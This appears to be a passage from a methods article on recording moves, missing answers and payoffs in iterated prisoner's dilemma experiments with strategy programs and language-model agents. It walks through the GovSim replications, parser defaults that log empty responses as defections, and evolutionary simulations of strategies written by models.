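| Four | 75% | 22% |

The 85 per cent is the share of possible additions after which tit for tat came first (177 of 209), using results from 250 repetitions of each match. The earlier figure of 63 per cent is the share of single runs that tit for tat won in an unchanged field, so the higher figure does not mean that an extra opponent helped it. The table does show that a handful of newcomers seldom displaces tit for tat.

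Larger changes to the field of strategies do alter the rankings. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, tit for tat dropped to fourth, behind Borufsen's entry and two strategies more generous than tit for tat. In a field of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to ones that researchers had trained by computer, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker players. Borufsen's entry ranked highest among the originals, in sixteenth place. Several of the leading strategies were complex and aimed to outscore their partners, so Axelrod's recommendations to keep a strategy simple and not to try to outscore a partner, two of his five, seem to have depended on his field.

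Noise, a small chance that a move comes out as its opposite, also changed the rankings. With 1 per cent noise in the original field, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat finished behind Borufsen's entry, which was tenth. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for mistakes if the rules had included any. Some of their programs could cope anyway. In the field of 272, the best original entry came fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent.

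These runs support the claim that tit for tat deserved to win Axelrod's tournament. But a report of any strategy's score needs to include the full list of opponents and the chance of error just as much as the payoffs.

### What Axelrod-Python standardises

Knight and colleagues ran all of this with Axelrod-Python, an open-source library that many volunteers have helped write. *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) explains that the field needed such a library because researchers often tested a new strategy only against opponents they chose themselves, described it too vaguely for anyone to rebuild, or revised it without changing its name.

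Every strategy in the library is a short piece of code that receives the history of the match and returns a move. Labels state how far back the strategy looks, whether it uses chance and whether it inspects the opponent's code. Contributors must also supply a test. In the test for GRIM, which the library calls Grudger, one history has the opponent defect once and then cooperate three times, and the test fails unless GRIM defects next. Such a test catches programs that do not play the strategy they are named after, which is the most important mistake to catch in practice.

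The library also standardises matches. Its shared code pairs the players, applies noise, ends matches after a fixed or random number of rounds, and can keep the full history of every interaction. The developers archive numbered versions, so a paper that cites version 1.2.0 identifies the exact code, which dates from June 2016.

None of this can restore what earlier researchers failed to keep. In 2016 the developers described Axelrod's second tournament as the only well-known one whose full source code was available, but they later found that the program that ran the matches was missing. The library also suits players that are programs, because a program's code completely describes how it plays. A researcher can test a language model against the same opponents under the same match rules, but still has to record the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings separately.

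### "Cooperate or Collapse" and its replications

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) kept a fuller record than most. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same language model share a resource. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The five agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but the stock never recovers if it falls below 5 tons. The other two versions use the same mathematics for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. A group passes if its resource lasts twelve months.

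The best model, GPT-4o, passed in 53 per cent of runs across the three versions, and most models never passed. Piatti and colleagues published their code, prompts and dated model identifiers, repeated each simulation with five random seeds, and set the temperature to zero. The identifiers include details that the model names in the results omit, such as the fact that "Llama-3-70B" was a compressed copy of Meta's model made by a third party. They also acknowledge that a temperature of zero did not remove all randomness, because neither the software that runs the models nor the companies' servers guarantee identical output.

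*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), a replication published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reproduced the original results "to a large degree", including the finding that larger models do better. It also tested new agents in the simulation and found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size.

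In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found that the published code relied on outdated packages and that its setup files did not work, which the original researchers later fixed. With about 70 hours of computing time, they tested only the fishery and ran each setting three times. All eight models also tested in the original study passed or failed as before. Among the new models, DeepSeek-V3 passed every time, while groups of GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month.

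The two studies agreed on passing and failing but differed widely on over-usage, the share of catches that exceed the sustainable amount. For Llama 3 8B in the fishery, Piatti and colleagues report 21.4 per cent and Curvo and colleagues 86.7 per cent. The original paper's formula divides the number of excessive catches by the number of agents times the number of months survived. Llama 3 8B lasted one month in every original run, so the divisor was five and each run's result had to be a multiple of 20 per cent. The formula cannot produce 21.4 per cent with no variation between runs, so the program must have calculated something else. Identifying what it calculated would require the version of the code that produced the figure.

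Because the prompts were published, readers can also re-examine one of the main findings. Piatti and colleagues report that agents sustain the resource better when they consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, an idea from moral philosophy called universalisation. With this idea added to the prompt, Llama 3 8B passed the fishery test in one of five original runs and in all three of Curvo and colleagues' runs. But the added sentence also gave the sustainable catch for that month, which the agents otherwise had to work out themselves. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, later found that explicit numerical guidance worked better than abstract ethical prompts. At least part of the benefit may therefore have come from help with arithmetic, which readers could not have known if the prompt had been described only as "universalisation".

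Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups show why the matching rule belongs in the record too. When one GPT-4o mini agent was grouped with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others spoke to it, and the lake's fish lasted the full year in every run. With four GPT-4o mini agents and one DeepSeek-V3 agent, the fish lasted little more than a month.

### When the model no longer exists

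Even a perfect record does not allow an exact rerun if the model is no longer available. Researchers use commercial models through a company's servers and have no copy of their own. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, all three Claude models in *Cooperate or Collapse* are retired, and requests to them fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the four GPT versions in the study. These lists include four of the five models that ever kept a resource going for twelve months under the standard instructions: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The fifth, Qwen-110B, has public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can still run it.

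There are partial exceptions. Cloud companies that sell Claude on their own platforms set their own retirement dates, and OpenAI may arrange dedicated access for some customers after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It also acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies when a model is retired. For now, an outside researcher who doubts the GPT-4o result can reproduce the analysis from saved data or try a newer model, but cannot count on being able to query GPT-4o again.

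Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and the company removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. A researcher repeating the GovSim experiment on a current Claude model therefore cannot use the temperature of zero that Piatti and colleagues used. If the result differs, the new model and the new temperature are both possible causes.

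Newer results have the same problem. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 Nano, which had the lowest cooperation rate among the 25 models compared earlier, for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Researchers can reduce the problem by running at least one model with public weights alongside the commercial ones and saving a copy of its exact files. They should also keep every complete response from the commercial models, since it may be impossible to generate more later.

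## Recording moves

Complete responses also let researchers check the recorded moves. A program interprets what the model wrote and enters a move in the results file, and some programs enter a move even when the model wrote nothing.

### From the prompt to the executed move

Researchers often store four things as one "move": the prompt the agent received, its raw response, the move parsed from that response, and the move the game executed. The executed move determines the payoffs and appears in the next prompt. It can differ from the parsed move if the game adds random errors, as in Knight and colleagues' noisy tournaments.

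In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the parser searches the model's response for an option's label, such as J or F. A rule like this can fail when a model discusses both options before choosing one. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, read the move only from a final line that begins with "CONTRIBUTION".

The program must then translate the option into C or D. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had models choose between Option A and Option B, and the text describes A as defection. But in the main payoff table, two players who choose A get 6 each and two who choose B get 2 each, which makes A the cooperative option. A would be defection if the numbers were penalties, but the paper lists the highest number, 10, as the temptation payoff. If a program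 swaps the labels, it reports a cooperation rate of 80 per cent as 20 per cent, so the record should keep the original label as well as the C or D.

The table lists the fields in the record of one move. The last column shows example values from a move in the next section's match. Services measure the length of a response in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
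|---|---|---|
| Position | Match, round and player | Match 1, round 5, player B |
| Prompt | Every message sent for this move | The rules and the moves of rounds 1 to 4 |
| Raw response | The complete text, including any failed attempts | Empty |
| Ending | Length in tokens, and why the response stopped | Reached the length limit |
| Move read | The option label and its translation, or a blank | Blank |
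| Status | Valid, empty, cut off, unreadable or against the rules | Empty |
| Parser default | The move the program inserted, if any | D |
| Random error | Whether the game reversed the move | No |
| Executed move | The move that counted | D |

The field for the move read from each answer has to allow a blank. If it accepts only C and D, the program can't record a missing answer, and if it enters D instead, nobody can later tell that D from a chosen defection.

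### A six-round match

Suppose A and B play six rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both play tit for tat, except that B defects in round 2. In round 5 B means to cooperate, but its response arrives empty and the program enters D (defect) as its move. The table compares this match with the one they would have played if B's response had contained its move.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
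| A, in the record | C | C | D | C | D | D |
| B, in the record | C | D | C | D | **D** | D |
| A, if B's answer had arrived | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| B, if its answer had arrived | C | D | C | D | C | D |

B's defection in round 2 starts the alternating retaliation that tit for tat is prone to. In round 5, B should cooperate because A has just cooperated. But the program writes D, so A defects in round 6 as well, and the record ends in mutual defection. It contains 5 cooperative moves out of 12 (42 per cent) instead of 7 (58 per cent). A reader would also conclude that the players had stopped cooperating altogether, when they would have kept taking turns.

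One false entry changed two moves, because A chose to defect in round 6 in response to a defection that B never chose. Leaving out only the false entry therefore corrects little of the error, since 5 of the remaining 11 moves are cooperative, or 45 per cent. Counting only the nine moves made before the false entry appeared in a prompt gives 5 out of 9, or 56 per cent. That is closer to the true rate, but cutting every match at its first missing answer loses the final rounds, where players are most likely to defect.

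Bad entries can also produce more bad entries. *AVCORP* (2026), which trains models to detect deception in games, includes each round's output in the next prompt. Only 8 of 1,800 outputs hit the 1,280-token limit, but in two games truncated outputs came in consecutive rounds because of this reuse.

### Conditional cooperation rates

A conditional cooperation rate is the share of a player's moves that are cooperative after a given outcome in the previous round. Researchers can calculate it from the record of the match by grouping rounds, from the second onwards, by the player's previous outcome and counting how often the player cooperated in each group.

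| The player's previous payoff | A cooperates next | B cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperated) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| S (only the other defected) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| T (only the player defected) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| P (both defected) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Overall, A cooperated in half of its moves and B in a third. The conditional rates show that A cooperated both times after B had cooperated and never in the three rounds after B had defected. B cooperated in only one of the three rounds after A had cooperated. With B's intended move in round 5, it would have been two of the three, so the false entry makes B look less responsive to cooperation than it is.

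The previous outcome should come from the prompt, because a player can react only to the history it received. The next move should be the one the parser read, because a random error is not the player's decision. If B's defection in round 2 had been a random error, the record would have C as the move read and D as the move executed. B would then have cooperated after R and followed tit for tat throughout. Payoffs depend on the executed moves (see "Recording payoffs").

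Averages over many matches can hide what individual players do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small open models play four kinds of ten-round game, with and without messages between the players. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move at all nine opportunities in 91.5 per cent of its runs. A player who does this picks each option half the time. A player who tosses a coin has the same average, but changes its move only about half the time.

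Two tit-for-tat players can also alternate, as A and B do, but one cooperates while the other defects. In the two games for which Lorè and colleagues give this breakdown, most of Qwen's alternating pairs switched together from one option to the other, which two tit-for-tat players cannot do. A researcher can see this difference only if the record pairs the two players' moves round by round. Lorè and colleagues caution that nine transitions are too few to distinguish a lasting cycle from one that would have ended with more rounds.

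### Why six rounds cannot identify a strategy

A's moves fit tit for tat, but they also fit many other strategies. A strategy that reacts to the other player without using chance must specify one move for the first round, one for each of the two possible histories in the second, one for each of four in the third, and so on. Over six rounds, that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 moves. Only six of them appear in the match. The other 57 could each be C or D, so 2⁵⁷ strategies, about 144 quadrillion, would have produced the same six moves.

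Most of these strategies are bizarre, but some are plausible. One plays tit for tat for six rounds and then always defects. Strategies that use chance can also fit the recorded moves. Generous tit for tat, which leaves a third of defections unpunished with these payoffs, would have faced three defections in this match. The chance that it would have punished all three is (2/3)³, or 30 per cent.

B is harder to classify because the only strategy in the earlier table that fits all its moves is Random, which fits any sequence of moves. The next table counts the moves that don't fit each candidate strategy, first using the record as it stands, then leaving out the false entry, and finally using B's intended move and the match that would have followed.

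| Strategy | As recorded | Without round 5 | With B's intended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GRIM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 | 3 |

GRIM fits B's recorded moves best, because A defected in round 3 and B seems to have defected in every round from round 4 on. If every move has a 5 per cent chance of coming out wrong, each additional mismatch makes the moves 19 times (0.95/0.05) less likely under a given strategy. The record therefore favours GRIM over tit for tat by 19 to 1. A single empty response is responsible for this result, and the match with B's intended move favours tit for tat by the same margin.

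Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues automated this kind of comparison. They trained classifiers to recognise four strategies (ALLC, ALLD, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift) in artificial matches with error rates of 0 or 5 per cent, then applied the best classifier to ten-round matches between language models. Because GRIM was not one of the four, the classifier could only give a GRIM player another label or return low confidence. Training on random errors also doesn't protect the classifier against parser defaults. Random errors turn C into D and D into C, whereas a default always errs in the same direction and can recur round after round.

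More rounds help only if the candidate strategies would play differently in them. Further mutual defection after round 6 would not distinguish GRIM from tit for tat, but a single cooperative move by A would.

### Empty answers recorded as defections

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, had seven models play 1,855 games of five kinds. One kind was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, in which players could exchange messages before each move. Every model started with a rating of 1500, on a scale like the one used in chess. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that reasons at length before answering, seemed to stand out in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it reached 1886. The next best model had 1566.

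Kimi also seemed to be the only model that played this game strategically. Pechon-Elkins and Chun assumed that a player chooses an option with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the option's expected payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and at a higher λ it picks the option with the higher expected payoff more often. Kimi had a λ of 1.10, and the other six models were close to zero. In a single round against a cooperator, where defecting earns 2 more points, a λ of 1.10 means defecting 90 per cent of the time. The lowest possible λ is zero, so a player who usually cooperates gets the same value as one who chooses at random.

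Later in 2026 Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew these findings in a corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Kimi often ran out before reaching an answer, so the response came back empty and the parser silently recorded a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or 78 per cent. In the first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had suggested that sustained cooperation might require the kind of reasoning Kimi does, although its recorded cooperation rate had fallen from 77 to 5 per cent over the match.

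The table gives the cooperation rates for all seven models together. The last column follows from the paper's counts.

| Rounds | Among non-empty responses | As recorded | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.5% | 89.7% | 5% |
| 3–4 | 95.4% | 85.9% | 10% |
| 5–6 | 93.8% | 82.0% | 13% |
| 7–8 | 93.0% | 79.5% | 14% |
| 9–10 | 89.4% | 76.1% | 15% |
| 11–15 | 89.5% | 76.0% | 15% |

Cooperation fell by 5 percentage points among non-empty responses. Across all recorded moves, it appeared to decline steadily by about 14 points, but most of that decline came from a growing share of empty responses, nearly all of them from Kimi.

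Pechon-Elkins and Chun built a per-move validity mask to separate real moves from defaults. The mask is a list that marks each recorded move true if it can be recovered from the raw response and false otherwise. Researchers apply it before calculating anything, so only moves marked true count. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mask kept 21.7 per cent of Kimi's moves, 77.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and at least 99 per cent of every other model's.

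Gemini had a different problem from Kimi. Its responses were cut off, and the parser extracted moves from the unfinished reasoning. The cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent still include such moves, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun excluded only empty responses when calculating them. A paper that reports "valid" moves therefore needs to define what counts as valid.

Researchers also have to check validity separately for each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 99 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's moves were valid, but in a bluffing game only 14 per cent were. Pechon-Elkins and Chun dropped a model from the ratings for any game in which fewer than half its moves were valid.

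Kimi's false defections lowered its opponents' ratings, so a researcher has to recalculate the ratings without Kimi's matches, not just remove Kimi from the table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player outscores its opponent only by defecting while the other cooperates, so a player that defects in almost every round can hardly lose to a cooperative one. The other models won none of their matches against Kimi, and their ratings averaged 1417, well below the starting value.

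The mask has the same limitation as leaving out the false entry in the six-round match. If another model defected because its prompt listed a defection by Kimi, the mask still marks that response as valid, since the model did give it. The cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent may therefore understate how often the other models would have cooperated with a partner that answered.

No default move for unreadable responses is neutral in every game. In an auction used as a control, the parser replaced unreadable bids with half of the bidder's private value, which is the best possible bid. A model that never answered would therefore have earned a perfect score for rationality. In that auction, 88.8 per cent of Kimi's responses were unusable.

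### Missing data read as zero

A similar error produced one of the first version's most striking results. In the bluffing game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have either that number or a higher one. The player with the higher claim earns points, but the other player can challenge the claim and gains if it was false. The bluff rate is how often players with a number of 3 or lower make a false claim.

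Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested framing by replacing the game's narrative with a formal or minimal description. Claude Haiku 4.5's bluff rate appeared to drop from 59 per cent to exactly zero. They concluded that the narrative switched strategic behaviour on and off.

The files for the two new descriptions lacked the field with the history of each round, which the analysis program used to count bluffs. The program therefore counted zero bluffs out of zero opportunities and reported the result as 0.0, when it should have reported a missing value.

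The raw records still contained the moves, and 1,199 of the 1,200 were valid. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun recalculated the rates, the new descriptions did not change Claude Haiku's bluffing rate but increased GPT-4o Mini's eightfold. Because each condition had only ten games, they treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. Framing affected a different model from the one first reported, and in the opposite direction.

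Checking the number of observations would have caught the mistake. Any program that reports a rate should also report how many moves the rate is based on, and it should stop or warn the user if there are none.

### Whether to leave out invalid moves

Studies handle unreadable answers in incompatible ways. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the program asks once more and records a defection if that fails. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition for language-model agents, records a cooperative move in its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma without asking again. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) reuses the agent's previous answer. In the six-round match, the *MINDGAMES* rule would have recorded the correct move by luck, and the other two would have recorded a false D unless a repeated request had succeeded.

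*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* defends its default as conservative because it avoids discarding matches. That is reasonable if the researcher wants to show that models cooperate, since the missing answers count against that claim. But the default favors the claim that a model defects or plays strategically, as Kimi's case shows.

A better argument for keeping the defaults is that leaving out invalid moves can itself bias a result, because answers do not go missing at random. For example, a model may reason longer before defecting than before cooperating. A length limit would then remove more defections than cooperative moves, making the model look too cooperative. Nobody knows whether this happened to Kimi. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), formatting errors were much more common in the first round than later. Excluding them would mostly remove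 opening moves, the only ones players make before seeing what the others do.

Some researchers may also want to know how a whole system behaves, including its length limit and its rule for missing answers. If a deployed agent withholds cooperation whenever it fails to respond in time, its partners experience a defection, whatever the model would have answered. A record that counts missing answers as defections describes that system correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a fact about the model.

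Researchers can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. In rounds 11 to 15 of the audit, 3,397 of 4,000 responses were not empty, and 89.5 per cent of these were cooperative. The cooperation rate for all 4,000 is 76 per cent if all 603 missing moves would have been defections, and 91 per cent if all would have been cooperative. Recording missing moves as D by default always gives the lower limit, and recording them as C gives the upper one. These limits do not account for the effect of a false entry on later moves, which researchers have to assess separately.

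When few answers are missing, the rule for handling them may hardly matter. Lorè and colleagues excluded 39 of 19,200 matches because of errors, then repeated the analysis with the inserted moves and the unfinished matches included. None of their 96 comparisons gained or lost statistical significance. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* excludes unreadable answers, which were under 1 per cent for every model and game. Even if all of GPT-5 Nano's missing moves had been cooperative, its cooperation rate would have risen from 1.5 per cent to at most about 2.5 per cent.

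Even a low failure rate can change the outcome in some games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six players each contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their total falls short of 120 units, they risk losing everything they have kept. A group in which everyone contributes 2 each time reaches the target exactly. If a program recorded one unreadable answer as 0, the total would be 118, and the group would miss the target because of one move in sixty.

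Researchers should state which rule they chose and report the number of missing answers for each model, game and round, with the reasons for them. They should also report the result for valid moves alone, the two limits, and the number of valid moves that came after a default in the same match. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between models, shows that this takes little effort. Its log labels every move the program had to supply, so the paper could report that there were 20 in 3,800 rounds, all from one model whose requests had exceeded the provider's rate limit, and that the affected rounds were excluded.

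If most answers are missing, reporting cannot make up for them. Kimi's true cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma could lie anywhere in a range 78 percentage points wide, and only new matches with a higher token limit would narrow that range.

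## Recording payoffs

The empty response in the six-round match also changed the score. A finished with 10 points and B with 15, but they would have had 13 and 18 if B's answer had arrived. These are the points the program awarded. The prompt may have described different payoffs to the agents, and the agents may have been pursuing something else.

### Points awarded, described and pursued

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play two suspects under interrogation, with penalties instead of rewards. If both choose Option A, each gets a penalty of 6, and if both choose Option B, each gets 2. If only one chooses A, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. The prompt tells each player to keep its total penalty low, so A is defection and B is cooperation.

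An agent that mistook the penalties for rewards would also think it was playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the moves swapped. It would expect more from B whatever the other player did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), and it would expect both players to do better if both chose A than if both chose B. If it chose B to exploit its partner, the researcher would record that choice as cooperation.

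The wording of some prompts could lead a model to make this mistake. Han and colleagues used prompts from an earlier framework, FAIRGAME, whose Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. They kept the wording to match the published prompts and caution against attributing differences between languages to language alone. With the original payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose B in 69 per cent of its moves in Chinese and 51 per cent in Arabic, compared with 26 to 44 per cent in the other three languages. This is consistent with the wording sometimes leading it to aim for high numbers. But GPT-5.4 Nano chose B no more often in Chinese and Arabic than in the other languages, so the wording did not affect every model in this way.

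Researchers can mix up gains and penalties too. Such a mix-up seems to explain the contradictory payoff table described under "Recording moves", because Huynh and colleagues treat the same numbers as penalties in their results, as does the 2026 paper by largely the same team. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards A when playing in Vietnamese for a tenth of the usual payoffs, Huynh and colleagues suggest that it mistakenly tried to maximise its penalties. But a player who wants the highest penalty for itself should choose B. Choosing A fits a model that understood the game and defected, or one that mistook the penalties for gains and cooperated. Asking the model before the match whether it would rather receive a 2 or a 6 would help distinguish these explanations.

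### Checking points against the payoff rule

A log should contain the payoff rule in the code and the points each player received in each round. A researcher can then recalculate the points from the executed moves and compare them with the logged points.

This check requires the points from each round as well as the totals. Suppose a program confused the two players whenever only one of them defected, giving 5 to the cooperator and 0 to the defector. In the six-round match, A would finish with 15 points and B with 10. The joint payoff would still be 25 and the cooperation rate 42 per cent, so neither would show the error. The points for round 2 would show it, because B defected alone and received 0 instead of 5.

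Han and colleagues ran the same game with ten sets of payoffs, in batches over several sessions, so they could easily have filed a batch under the wrong set. To catch this automatically, their analysis program produces tables only if the points in every game match the intended payoffs to within one part in a million.

The check can't detect a false move. B's inserted defection in round 5 earned both players 1 point, the rule's payoff for mutual defection, so the log would pass. A researcher also can't calculate the correct score from the payoff rule alone, because the totals of 13 and 18 depend on assuming that both players would have continued with tit for tat.

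### Four measures of the same match

The joint payoff is the sum of both players' points. Researchers can make it easier to interpret by normalising it so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. Over six rounds, these earn 12 and 36 points respectively, so the recorded match, with a joint payoff of 25, has a normalised payoff of (25 − 12)/(36 − 12), or 0.54. If B had played its intended move, the joint payoff would have been 31 and the normalised payoff 0.79.

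| Six-round match | Points | Joint payoff | Normalised | Gap | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 18, 18 | 36 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| A and B, with B's intended move | 13, 18 | 31 | 0.79 | 5 | 58% |
| Players take turns defecting | 15, 15 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| ALLD against ALLC | 30, 0 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 | 50% |
| A and B, as recorded | 10, 15 | 25 | 0.54 | 5 | 42% |
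| Both always defect | 6, 6 | 12 | 0.00 | 0 | 0% |

An individual score measures how much a player earned, and a cooperation rate measures how often it cooperated. In the recorded match, B earned more, but A cooperated in three rounds and B in only two, so the two measures rank the players in opposite orders. The joint payoff cannot rank them because it is one number for the pair.

Two players can have a high joint payoff even when one exploits the other. When ALLD plays ALLC, ALLD earns all the points, yet the pair earns more than A and B did in the recorded match. With these payoffs, one defection in a round lowers the joint payoff from 6 to 5, and a second lowers it to 2. The joint payoff therefore falls mainly when both players defect in the same round.

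The gap between the players' scores reveals exploitation only if one player does most of the exploiting. Players who make the same move get the same points, so the gap comes entirely from rounds in which only one defects. It equals T − S multiplied by the difference in how many times each player defected alone. B did so twice and A once, so the gap is 5. Han and colleagues confirmed that the equivalent rule held exactly in every match they collected. They caution against treating a small gap as evidence that a model values fairness, since two players who always defect also finish with equal scores.

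Researchers who normalise an individual score should say so, because the normalised score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When ALLD plays ALLC, ALLD scores (30 − 6)/(18 − 6), or 2, and ALLC scores −0.5. If B had made its intended move in round 5, it would have scored 1, the same as a player in a fully cooperative match, even though it defected in half the rounds.

### Why a score depends on the opponents

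Over six rounds, two strategies would earn these points against three opponents:

| | Against ALLC | Against tit for tat | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| **ALLD** | 30 | 10 | 6 |

If each strategy plays all three opponents once, ALLD averages 15.3 points and tit for tat 13.7. Adding a second tit-for-tat player as a fourth opponent reverses the ranking, with tit for tat averaging 14.75 and ALLD 14. Tit for tat then ranks first even though it never outscores the player it is facing.

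The mix of opponents can also change because of the scores, for instance if people copy whichever strategy is doing well. Replicator dynamics is a model of this process in which strategies that earn more than the population's average grow in share and the others shrink. In its simplest step-by-step form:

new share = old share × (strategy's average payoff ÷ population's average payoff)

Suppose half the population plays tit for tat and half plays ALLD, and everyone meets opponents in those proportions. Tit for tat averages (18 + 5)/2, or 11.5 points, and ALLD averages (10 + 6)/2, or 8, so the population averages 9.75. After one step, the share playing tit for tat rises to 0.5 × 11.5/9.75, or 59 per cent.

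The starting mix determines which strategy spreads. If only 10 per cent of players use tit for tat, they average 6.3 points and the defectors average 6.4, so tit for tat's share shrinks. It grows only if it exceeds one ninth. A report that a strategy "won" an evolutionary simulation therefore needs to include the starting shares.

### Letting language models write the strategies

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) studied selection among strategies that language models wrote before play. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. Under each of three prompts, a model described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words and then turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

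Zúñiga Bolívar then used the payoffs in a Moran process, a model of selection in a small population, and ran it 500 times for each condition. Each of twelve agents had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that kind for every match. At each step a copy of one agent replaced another, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. The process ended when all twelve had the same attitude.

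The table shows the share of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over when agents used strategies from the basic prompt. Populations started with either four agents of each kind, or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other kinds. The noise level was 10 per cent.

| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
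| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| *If payoffs made no difference* | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies did much worse than chance, as they had in the original experiment. This could not have been predicted from matches between the two kinds alone, in which GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.08 points a round and its cooperative ones 1.07. The difference came from matches within each kind, where cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 and aggressive ones 1.02.

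Noise removed most of this advantage when aggressive agents started in the majority. Across all three prompts, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of these runs. The paper reports that they exceeded the 67 per cent expected by chance in two of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, but its table shows three, all with Google's models.

One of the other prompts asked each model to criticise and rewrite its strategies. In runs without noise that began with an aggressive majority, Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies took over 59 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent for the originals. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such refinement may make aggressive outcomes more likely. But these rewritten strategies earned 2.43 points a round against one another, up from 1.00. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation 3, so they must have been cooperating much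 of the time. A population they took over would earn far more than one taken over by the originals, so a record of these runs should include the final population's payoffs as well as its label.

Each model wrote only one set of strategies per prompt, so the 500 runs show how much luck affected selection but not how a second set from the same model would have performed. The first version of the paper used two incomplete sets from Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After the correction, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations with an equal start and no noise, up from nine.

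### Hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to much larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games with many players. Half the prompts asked for strategies that put the group first ("collective"), and half for ones that put the player first ("selfish"). Because the strategies were written in advance, no model had to answer in every round, and groups could have up to 256 players. Writing them in advance also lets a developer read a strategy before deploying it.

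In one experiment, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude, then played 20-round games in groups of either 4 or 64. Afterward they compared results and tended to copy whoever had done better. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from the lowest possible total payoff in the game to the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
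|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

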